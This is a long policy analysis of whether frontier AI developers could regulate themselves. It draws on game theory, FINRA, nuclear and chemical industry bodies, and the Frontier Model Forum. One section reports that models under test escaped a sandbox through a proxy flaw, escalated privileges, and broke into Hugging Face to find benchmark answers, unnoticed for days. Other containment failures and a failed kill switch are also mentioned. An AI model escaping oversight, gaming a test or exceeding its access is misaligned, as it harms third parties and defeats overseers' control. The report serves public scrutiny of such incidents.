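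Olson's argument concerns who will pay, but companies also have to keep to the code when they could profit by breaking it. Economists usually study that problem with a repeated game. Suppose n identical companies share a total profit of M in each round. If they all finish their promised tests before releasing a model, each earns M/n per round. A company that skips the tests releases first and earns all of M in that round. The others then abandon the code, and nobody earns anything afterwards.

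Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar of profit in the next round. It falls if companies are impatient or doubt that there will be a next round. Keeping to the code is worth (M/n)/(1 − δ) in total, while cheating is worth M. The code therefore holds if:

(M/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ M, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

| Number of companies | Lowest discount factor at which the code holds |
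|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.98 |
| 3,200 | 0.9997 |

Five companies can keep an agreement if they value next year's dollar at 80 cents or more, but fifty must value it at 98 cents or more. This supports Olson's view that small groups cooperate more easily, and it suggests that FINRA needs compulsory membership more than an AI body would.

But the result assumes that the companies expect the contest to go on. Suppose each of the five thinks there is only a 70% chance of another round, perhaps because one developer might pull permanently ahead. Then the discount factor is at most 0.70, even if the companies are perfectly patient, and the code fails. The contest would last 3.3 rounds on average, and a fifth of the profit for 3.3 rounds is only two-thirds of what a company would get at once by cheating. Three companies could still sustain the code, but not four.

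A round in this game is the time the other companies take to notice cheating and respond. If the 70% is the chance that the contest continues for another year, a tribunal that takes a year to rule makes each round a year long, and the code fails. If auditors caught the cheating within six months, the chance of reaching the next round would be about 84%, and the code would hold among five companies. The longest round at which the code still holds is about seven and a half months for five companies and just under three months for twelve.

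The game also assumes that a cheat takes the whole market and that profits disappear once the code collapses. Neither assumption is realistic for AI safety. A developer that skipped its tests might double its share of the profit for one round, from 20% to 40%. If the code then collapsed, all five would keep selling models, so the punishment would be much milder than the game assumes. If a company earns C in each round under the code, D in the round when it cheats and P in each round after the collapse, the condition becomes δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

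| What each company earns after the collapse | Lowest discount factor, if cheating doubles a company's share for one round |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| Half of what it earned before | 0.67 |
| 90% of what it earned before | 0.91 |

The last row is probably closest to the truth, unless the code's collapse would bring heavy regulation or frighten customers away from every developer. If companies would be almost as profitable without the code, even five of them would need strong confidence in the future to keep to it.

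Five companies that can sustain an agreement to keep their safety promises can also sustain one to go easy on each other. In his April article, Thomas mentions the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, in which Nasdaq dealers kept their profit margins wide by avoiding price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats for the public. Good relations among members would make complaints rarer, and it would be hard to tell whether the members were behaving better or overlooking each other's violations.

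### What a penalty would have to cost

A tribunal that finds a breach needs a penalty large enough to matter to the company. The $1.5 billion cost of the six-week delay in the example is a useful benchmark, because a developer would save roughly that much by skipping six weeks of tests. The table compares this amount with what existing bodies have charged.

| Penalty | Amount | Time the new model takes to earn it |
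|---|---|---|
| PMCPA charge for six matters, all lost on appeal | £78,000 | Under 5 minutes |
| FINRA's largest fine of 2025, against Robinhood | $26 million | 19 hours |
| All FINRA fines in 2025 | $77.6 million | 2.3 days |
| All fines and repaid profits that FINRA ordered from 2020 to 2024 | $402 million | 12 days |
| Six-week delay | $1.5 billion | 45 days |

FINRA's total fines would have fallen by 15% without the Robinhood fine, which Chief Investment Officer describes in *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. That fine was large by FINRA's standards, but a frontier AI developer could earn the same amount in less than a day.

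The $1.5 billion overstates the cost of waiting, because running a model is expensive and some customers would buy it six weeks later. But even $500 million in lost profit would be 19 times the Robinhood fine.

A developer would also consider its chance of avoiding a fine. If it thought the tribunal had a 50% chance of ruling against it, the fine would have to be $3 billion to offset a gain of $1.5 billion. FINRA has this problem with much smaller sums. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

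Suspending the model is a better penalty because its cost rises with the model's revenue. Three months off the market would cost the developer $3 billion without anyone having to calculate a fine. But if the suspension had to wait for a three-year appeal like Alpine's, nobody would still be using the model by then, at the pace of Anthropic's recent Opus releases.

Alpine's case also suggests a way around this. According to the law firm Stradley Ronon, the appeal automatically suspended the firm's expulsion but not a separate order to stop charging unfair prices. An AI tribunal could likewise keep an order to finish the missing tests in force during an appeal while suspending the fine.

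Courts might still object to an urgent suspension. Hoefer notes that in 2024 a federal appeals court objected to letting FINRA expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. The law professor Kevin Frazier has written a paper on whether a FINRA for AI would be constitutional, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The safest course would be to give the supervisor a few days to confirm or lift each suspension.

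Expulsion is the hardest penalty to transfer to an AI tribunal. FINRA expelled 19 firms from 2020 to 2024 with little effect on its own operations. A voluntary AI tribunal that expelled a developer would lose a fifth of its budget and free the company from the code, which the company might want. If the law required membership, expulsion would shut down a product that millions of people use, so the panel would be very reluctant to order it.

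FINRA has also hesitated to impose lesser penalties. Kahn cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting of the first year in which FINRA could label risky brokerages "restricted". FINRA applied the label to no firm, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it.

### Thomas's two designs

Thomas proposes a supervisor with legal powers to address most of these problems. In his April article, he welcomes a small membership because it is easier to watch, but admits that it also concentrates power in companies with outsized political influence. He therefore calls for independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene.

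By July the idea had powerful supporters, among them Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Thomas changed several details.

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Companies above limits that might include computing power, revenue and research spending | Anyone maintaining a model trained with at least 10^26 operations |
| Industry seats on the board | One for each member | Elected by the members, perhaps after a period with one for each founder |
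| Independent seats | Some, subject to the agency's approval | Two or three more than the industry has |
| Funding | Fees from developers | A levy on companies that sell computing power |
| Supervisor | A new agency | A new body in the Commerce Department, built from part of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |

The membership threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and only a handful of models now exceed it. Thomas concedes that this measures the size of the training run, not what the model can do. He would therefore let the supervisor update the figure and eventually replace it with a test of capability. Members would have no control over the threshold, because it determines who pays and who votes. The supervisor could also bring in individual companies that had arranged their affairs to stay below it. Foreign developers would have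 to obey the rules but could not vote on them.

The July board would largely solve the panel problem. Suppose the five developers each had a founding seat and there were seven independent governors. If developer A appealed to the board against a ruling in developer B's favour, both would withdraw, leaving three rivals and seven independents. The rivals would then need three independents to form a majority, whereas on the original panel they could form one by themselves.

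Choosing the independents is then the important decision. Thomas would require each new governor to win separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independents. This should keep out anyone the companies consider ignorant, but it also lets them keep out anyone they consider too strict. The supervisor could veto a candidate but not impose one. The first independents would have to be chosen differently, because nobody would yet be in place to vote for them.

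Thomas also expects members to want enforcement, since a rule may burden a developer's rival much more than the developer itself. He is probably right, as competitors bring many complaints to the NAD. This motive is useful when members file complaints, but harmful if they also judge them. His design partly separates these roles by giving investigations to full-time staff and reserving formal rulings for the rare disputes that the parties cannot settle.

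### Whether a narrow membership invites capture

Hoefer supports a FINRA for AI and accepts that it should cover only developers of truly frontier models, not start-ups that build on other companies' models. But he thinks having only a handful of members would make capture a more serious danger than at FINRA. Like Thomas, he would not let members set the membership threshold. He would also have the government review serious penalties before they took effect, and would end the arrangement after five years unless Congress renewed it.

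Thomas replied in April that every form of regulation risks capture, and that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying. An SRO would at least bring some of that into the open. He also thinks incumbents would gain little by writing rules that kept newcomers out, because the cost of training a frontier model already does.

This answers only half of the objection. Incumbents can also capture a body by making its rules weak, and the price of computing power does not prevent that. Thomas seems to see the danger, because his July article says that an SRO left alone would do best for itself by writing one adequate set of rules and then stopping. He would let the supervisor demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, write its own if the response was inadequate, and bring cases that the SRO had ignored.

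So the design depends heavily on the supervisor, which has its own weaknesses. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, and he relies on the SRO's board to resist political pressure. CAISI, the agency he would build on, has been unstable. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. That decision may have had more to do with politics than conflicts of interest, but it shows how easily a rule against past ties can exclude people who know the subject.

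Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader …*, draws on the record of financial regulation to argue that SROs can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Judging complaints is a fairly narrow role, so a tribunal that ruled on the tests developers had promised, while a public agency set the thresholds, would fit this view better than Thomas's SRO, which would do both.

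### What outsiders and a supervisor would each solve

| Problem | Independent panellists | Government supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals judge the case | Solve it, if enough of them understand the evidence | Can correct a biased ruling, but only afterwards |
| A member threatens to leave | No help | Solves it if the law makes membership compulsory |
| Members go easy on each other | Help once a case arrives | Can bring its own cases |
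| Fines are too small | No help unless the code allows larger penalties | Can suspend a model if the law gives it the power |
| Members decide who has to join | Can outvote them | Solves it by setting the threshold itself |
| Few experts have no ties to a developer | Have the same problem | Has the same problem, with lower salaries |

Independent panellists are easier to arrange than a supervisor. Developers could agree now that only outsiders will vote, which would deal with the worst feature of the five-member panel. Creating a supervisor requires a law, and in December 2026 *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a FINRA for AI among the ideas people had suggested.

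As a temporary substitute, Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, which allows companies to cooperate under government sponsorship, to set up a voluntary body without exposing its members to antitrust suits. The government could then buy AI only from developers that met the body's standards. A company that left would lose its federal contracts, which would worry a developer that sells a lot to the government but might not trouble one that sells mostly to consumers.

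## Testing whether developers share one reputation

Unless a law compels them, developers will fund and obey a tribunal only if they gain something from it. The gain usually proposed is protection of their shared reputation. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that associations imposed them only in industries that people thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Frontier AI now has that kind of image. But people can dislike an industry without punishing one company for another's mistakes.

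### How one company's failure gives rivals a reason to act

Suppose five developers sell AI models, and one of them, A, can spend $500 million on tests that cut its chance of a serious accident by 10 percentage points. An accident would destroy $10 billion of business. Whether A runs the tests, and whether its rivals care, depends on who would bear that loss.

| Who bears the loss | What A saves by testing, on average | What each rival saves if A tests | Result |
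|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | $1 billion | Nothing | A tests, and its rivals have no reason to check |
| A bears 40% and its four rivals share 60% | $400 million | $150 million | A skips the tests unless its rivals can make it run them |
| A alone, and half of the lost business goes to its rivals | $1 billion | Minus $125 million | A tests, but its rivals would rather it didn't |

In the second row, the developers share a reputation. A would spend $500 million to save $400 million, so it skips the tests, although the industry would save $1 billion. Each rival has $150 million at stake and would be willing to help pay for an inspector. The spillover loss therefore gives rivals a reason to police A, but it also tempts A to rely on their good conduct. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats this free riding as a basic obstacle to self-regulation.

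Which effect is stronger depends on whether the rivals can see what A is doing and penalize it, as the repeated-game condition assumes. Having few companies helps with this, as it does with funding a tribunal. With 50 companies, each rival would have only about $12 million at stake.

### The nuclear operators' inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American nuclear operators had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews for the standard account, *Hostages of Each Other*. He described the industry's earlier safety practices as appalling and judged INPO a powerful force for change. His title refers to the operators' position after Three Mile Island, when another accident at any plant could have threatened every plant in the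 country.

INPO's members are the companies that run commercial reactors in the United States. Mergers have reduced their number from more than 50 at the start to about two dozen. Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of about 20 people, some on loan from other operators, to each plant for about two weeks. The team watches people work and checks equipment and records. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

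INPO reveals the ratings at a closed annual meeting of its members' chief executives instead of publishing them, so anyone with a poorly rated plant has to face the other chief executives.

Operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, up to a limit that is now above $150 million per reactor.

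The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them, backs up INPO. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), record that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its own assessment of a member. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the agency as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

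Peer pressure alone sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a damning assessment of its management, and the top executives left in 1988.

The nuclear industry's safety record improved. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a study for a federal commission, reports that the average radiation dose among exposed workers had fallen by more than 90% since the accident. Nuclear plant workers were a fifth to a quarter as likely to suffer serious injury or illness as workers at plants that burn fossil fuels.

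It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every operator belongs, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out that the accident also led to more regulation and stricter enforcement. Serious lapses continued, including a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. INPO's secrecy makes its contribution even harder to check. Stoneturn's team could not get access to anyone at INPO during its eight-week study.

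### The chemical industry's pledge

Chemical companies had just as much reason to worry about sharing one reputation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In industry polls, people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

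In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The association did not inspect its members. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and submitted a report signed by its chief executive. King and Lenox note that a company could have met the requirement to keep cutting waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

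King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. The method had four steps:

1. Add up each plant's reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by how dangerous each one is. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
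2. Estimate what a plant of that size, in that line of business, would normally release that year, and measure how far above or below this figure the plant was.
3. Average the plants into one score for each firm and track how the score changed from year to year.
4. Compare the changes for members and non-members, allowing for differences such as size, starting performance and how well known the firm was. (King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which names they recognised.)

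Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Its progress sped up after 1990 because non-members improved faster, while members continued at about their old pace.

King and Lenox also ran a version of the analysis that gave each firm its own baseline, to allow for differences they could not measure. In that version, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. The estimate relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. So there is no sign that Responsible Care made its members clean up faster, and only moderate evidence that they lagged.

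King and Lenox attribute the lag to opportunism. Membership worked as a "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike, and after an accident a member could cite the code as proof that it had not been negligent. Poor performers therefore had the most to gain from joining.

The programme may still have given companies what they most wanted, which was a better shared reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that the harm one chemical company's accident did to the others grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the industry formed its new institution. If both studies are right, the companies repaired their common reputation without cleaning up any faster. This seriously weakens the hope that a shared reputation will make AI developers careful, because they could protect it with better public relations instead.

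Later research is more mixed. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used data on 2,963 plants and found fewer accidents at members' plants after correcting for the kinds of firm that chose to join. Their companion study of 3,278 plants, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), found that members polluted more than comparable non-members. This may be because an explosion makes the news and frightens people about every chemical plant, while few people notice a slight rise in reported emissions. If so, a shared reputation would give AI developers a reason to prevent spectacular failures but little reason to check whether a rival had finished its biology tests.

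The industry eventually tightened the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it replied to the research that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, independent certification became compulsory for all participants in 2005.

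### Why INPO is hard to copy

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Every US operator | About one firm in ten | No body with inspection powers exists |
| Who checks | Visiting teams that include peers | The company itself | Mostly the company, with some outside evaluators |
| Who learns the result | Rival chief executives, in private | The trade association | Whoever reads what the company publishes |
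| Who can punish | The insurer and the NRC | The association, which expelled nobody | State authorities, within narrow laws |
| Competition for customers | Little at first | Yes | Intense |

INPO is good evidence that a concentrated, hazardous industry can discipline itself, and frontier AI is even more concentrated. But INPO did it through confidential inspections, with a regulator that could close a plant, and among companies that mostly did not compete. In the 1980s a typical utility sold power in its own territory at state-approved prices, so it could show its worst practices to visitors from another utility without losing customers. INPO survived after several states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, so limited competition may matter more for starting such a body than for keeping it going.

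INPO is also not a tribunal, since it hears no complaints from outsiders and publishes no rulings. Operators would probably tell its inspectors less if they expected their mistakes to become public. The nuclear example therefore supports peer inspection of AI developers much better than it supports a panel that judges them in public.

### The Hugging Face breach

The best test of whether AI developers share a reputation came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures whether AI agents can exploit real software flaws. OpenAI had set both models to refuse fewer requests than usual. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes what happened, based on OpenAI's account.

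The models were working in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in a cache proxy, an intermediary server that stores copies of files, and used it to get out. They then gained higher privileges until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They concluded that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the benchmark, and broke in. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that nobody at OpenAI had directed the attack and that nobody there knew about it for several days.

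Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the OpenAI hack "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026). A week after the disclosure, Constantin reported in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the models had reached four accounts. Researchers told her that the attack was noisy and old-fashioned and that better defences could have stopped it.

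By the end of September, Fladgate reports, Google, Anthropic and Meta had confirmed containment failures of their own, some of which reached live systems. More incidents at OpenAI also became public. Australia's prime minister revealed that one of its agents had got into a government portal for Medicare statistics in June, and other incidents involved US federal agencies. On 20 September an automatic kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

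### Who paid for the breach

If the developers share a reputation, the breach should have harmed Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The harm could have come from the public, customers or governments.

#### The public

Before the breach, voters clearly rated the companies differently. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a survey of 1,566 registered voters in early May. They viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably, by 20 points on average, and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI unfavourably, by 20 to 42 points.

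In August, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab published a survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 on whether they trusted AI leaders to act responsibly. The results, as reported by the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk in *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026), were much closer together.

| Executive | Net view among voters, May | Young adults who distrust him, August |
|---|---|---|
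| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | −3 | 65% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | −33 | About 75% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | −51 | About 70% |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | −66 | About 70% |

The surveys don't show whether the breach hurt all the developers' reputations, because they used different questions and sampled different age groups. Altman did no worse in August than rivals whose models had not attacked Hugging Face, but the change in ratings could have nothing to do with the breach. A proper test would have put the same questions to similar people in June and August. If the rivals' ratings fell along with OpenAI's, the developers shared a reputation, whereas a fall in OpenAI's rating alone would mean its reputation was separate. The rivals' ratings might instead have risen.

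Other polls ask about AI companies as a single category, as YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) did in November. Answers to such a question can show that people distrust the industry, but not whether one company's conduct is the reason.

Much of the distrust has other sources. Voters in the May survey worried about jobs, misinformation, water and electricity. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that the causes go back decades and that AI is "just the latest iteration". On the podcast ChinaTalk, the writer Jasmine Sun said that after the breach, fear of rogue agents had merged with general hostility to AI companies, especially over data centres. On the same episode, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that the public cared much. If people mainly object to data centres, a developer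 could remain unpopular however well it policed its rivals' safety tests.

#### Customers and revenue

None of these surveys measured whether anyone stopped buying from OpenAI. Total sales would not reliably show this, because a company in a fast-growing market can lose trust and still sell more. The best evidence would be contract renewal rates among business customers at OpenAI and its rivals, before and after the disclosure. The companies have those figures, and an industry body could collect them in confidence.

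Another method is to see how rivals' share prices move after an accident. An analyst could try this on Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but it would not work for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose shares did not trade publicly in July.

Customers may be more forgiving than the public. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 52% for arms manufacturers. But among people who used AI every day, 41% were favourable and 34% unfavourable. These daily users were the only group that liked the companies on balance, and they are the most likely to be paying customers.

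#### Governments

Governments gave the clearest sign that AI developers' fates are linked, because much of their response covered the whole industry. California's governor ordered work on independent oversight of AI companies and a kill switch for rogue models, whoever made them. The president of the European Commission said she would invite the main developers to discuss slowing frontier AI development.

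The White House accord, a voluntary agreement with leading technology companies, treats its signatories alike. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. The same deadlines apply to OpenAI, whose models had attacked another company, and to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips.

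Under uniform treatment, a developer faces new rules whenever a rival slips, so it has a good reason to watch that rival. But it also has less reason to be more careful than everyone else, since its own care won't exempt it from those rules.

### Cooperation and rivalry since July

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a joint statement published in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

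Although many rivals signed the statement, it is weaker evidence of a shared reputation than it looks. People signed as individuals, so it binds no company. Some of them also wanted different things. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good and signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. The statement's argument is also about a race in which no company or country dares to slow down alone. An executive could sincerely fear that race and still be pleased when a competitor was embarrassed by its own model.

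Altman came closer to describing a shared reputation in September. He said people get "very scared" at any implication that some in the industry might not do the right thing, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He also said accidents were unavoidable and called for a culture of reporting them openly.

The most practical sign of cooperation is an agreement OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating in September, which would legally bind them to stress-test each other's models. This resembles INPO's peer inspections, but each company would get access only to the other's commercially available models, through the ordinary interface for software developers. Such testing would not have prevented the July breach, because one of the models involved was unreleased and the failure lay in OpenAI's sandbox and monitoring, which Anthropic's testers would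 not have seen. An INPO-style team would have visited the test environment and asked how long a runaway agent could operate before someone noticed. It would also have learned a lot about how a competitor builds its models, a problem the utilities of 1979 hardly faced.

Companies also united for a different purpose after the breach. Within days, many signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed, and OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. Dozens of companies, led by Nvidia, then formed an alliance to build open-source security tools. The common threat had quickly led companies to act together, but most of their action was aimed at Washington, and no signatory committed to inspecting another.

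Smaller rivals saw the cooperation on safety as a threat. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needed guardrails but objected to who would write them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" when Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver in his essay on slowing frontier AI development. Gomez's charge is compatible with a shared reputation, because companies that cooperate to protect that reputation can also cooperate to keep newcomers out. But the charge makes penalties harder to arrange. King and Lenox attribute part of the chemical association's weakness to antitrust rules, which often stop competitors from punishing one another.

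Meta's dissent is more fundamental. Zuckerberg argued that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinated intervention. This matches the first row of the table in the five-company example, where A bears all the harm from its accident and tests its models for its own sake. If he is right, a tribunal would add little. The breach is evidence against his view, because Hugging Face bore much of the harm and OpenAI took days to notice. Evidence for his view is that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model fell short in internal tests. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that in November the leaders of both companies pointed to their own voluntary pauses when they called for tighter rules. Those pauses fit Zuckerberg's account, although the leaders drew the opposite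 conclusion from them.

### Making rivals pay for each other's accidents

Developers that do not share enough of a reputation could create a shared cost by contract, as the law did for nuclear operators. Suppose that only 10% of the loss from A's accident falls on its four rivals. Each rival then has $25 million at stake in A's tests, which may not justify the cost of inspecting A. If all five developers agreed to pay $1 billion each towards the losses from any other member's accident, each rival would have $125 million at stake.

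The agreement would also give A less reason to test. Without it, A bears $9 billion of the loss and saves $900 million on average by testing. With it, the rivals cover $4 billion of that loss, and A saves only $500 million on average, exactly what the tests cost. A pool without inspections could therefore make accidents more likely. Nuclear operators have both a pool and inspections.

The hard part would be getting careful developers to sign, since they would mostly be paying for other companies' mistakes. Careless developers would have more reason to sign because they would gain the most from sharing losses, just as the dirtier chemical firms were more likely to join Responsible Care. Congress avoided this problem in the nuclear industry by requiring every operator to contribute.

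## Why the Frontier Model Forum has not become a tribunal

Developers that want to bind each other by contract could already do so through the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four of the five public disputes from 2025 and 2026 involved a member. But the Forum does research and shares information, and it publishes no rulings. By September 2026, three of its members were planning a separate body to set safety standards.

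### What the Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023. Their launch statement, *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, set out a research programme on topics such as adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. The founders also promised a public library of tests and secure channels for sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. According to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023), they invited other companies that developed and deployed frontier models, were dedicated to safety and would share what they learned.

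By 2024 the conditions for membership were stricter. According to its *Membership* page, the Frontier Model Forum required a company to publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing risk, and to show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release. A member also had to support outside evaluations and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. The Forum is a non-profit that does not lobby, and members' fees provide all of its funding. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, works under a board of members' representatives.

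Those fees are small. According to Siviq, a website that republishes data from non-profits' tax filings, the Forum took in $2.0 million in 2024 and spent $1.03 million. By Thomas's estimate, that spending would pay for about one year of a first-rate AI engineer's work. The PMCPA, which mostly judges drug advertising, took in roughly twice as much as the Forum. If the six members shared the $2.0 million equally, each paid about $330,000, which a model earning $1 billion a month brings in every 14 minutes. The Forum may have grown since, but a tribunal with 50 engineers would need about 50 times its 2024 spending.

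The Frontier Model Forum has five workstreams, on biology, cyber, nuclear risk, the security of AI systems and safety frameworks. It publishes issue briefs, technical reports and comments on government proposals, and it runs an AI Safety Fund. Its website menu has a section for each kind of publication but none for complaints or decisions.

Its most practical achievement is an agreement among members to share sensitive information. The Forum spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers on what the agreement should cover and what legal protection they needed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All the members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

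- flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent
- threats, such as an attempt to steal or tamper with a model
- signs that a model has a dangerous capability, for example in designing weapons or hacking

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership.

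Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the agreement works. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies' safety practices, described the details of the agreement's implementation and use as unclear. The Forum has since claimed concrete improvements at member firms, but it did not say how many items they had shared or give an example of a danger averted.

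### Whether the Forum can judge a member

None of these documents gives the Forum power to hear a complaint, find a member in breach or impose a penalty. Its bylaws may let the board end a company's membership, as trade associations' bylaws often do, but that is very different from ruling on a dispute. Sharing is voluntary, so a member that shares nothing does not break the sharing agreement.

The membership conditions are the closest thing the Forum has to a code. Anthropic probably still met them in February 2026, after it removed its pledge to pause, because a member only needs reviews that *may* delay a release. The conditions also describe what a company must show to join, but set no consequence for a member that later falls short.

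The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement does not include complaints among the nine permitted uses of shared information. Those uses, which the Forum lists in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), include improving safeguards, designing tests and planning for incidents. If OpenAI told Anthropic about a weakness in OpenAI's safeguards, Anthropic could check its own models for the same weakness, but it apparently could not take the information to a panel.

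### Seven explanations

Documents support some of the reasons people might give for the Forum's limits. Others are inferences from how the companies behave.

| Explanation | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Founding purpose | The founders set it up for research, best practice and information sharing | That this still holds it back |
| No common code | Each member writes its own safety framework | That a code would lead to a tribunal |
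| Antitrust exposure | The Forum designed its sharing system to comply with antitrust law | That the law deters it from judging members |
| Unwillingness to be judged by rivals | Meta opposes industry-wide coordination on safety | That other members feel the same way |
| Fear of lawsuits | The Forum warns that fear of liability discourages sharing | That it also deters members from creating a tribunal |
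| xAI's absence | xAI is not a member | That members will not accept judgment while xAI escapes it |
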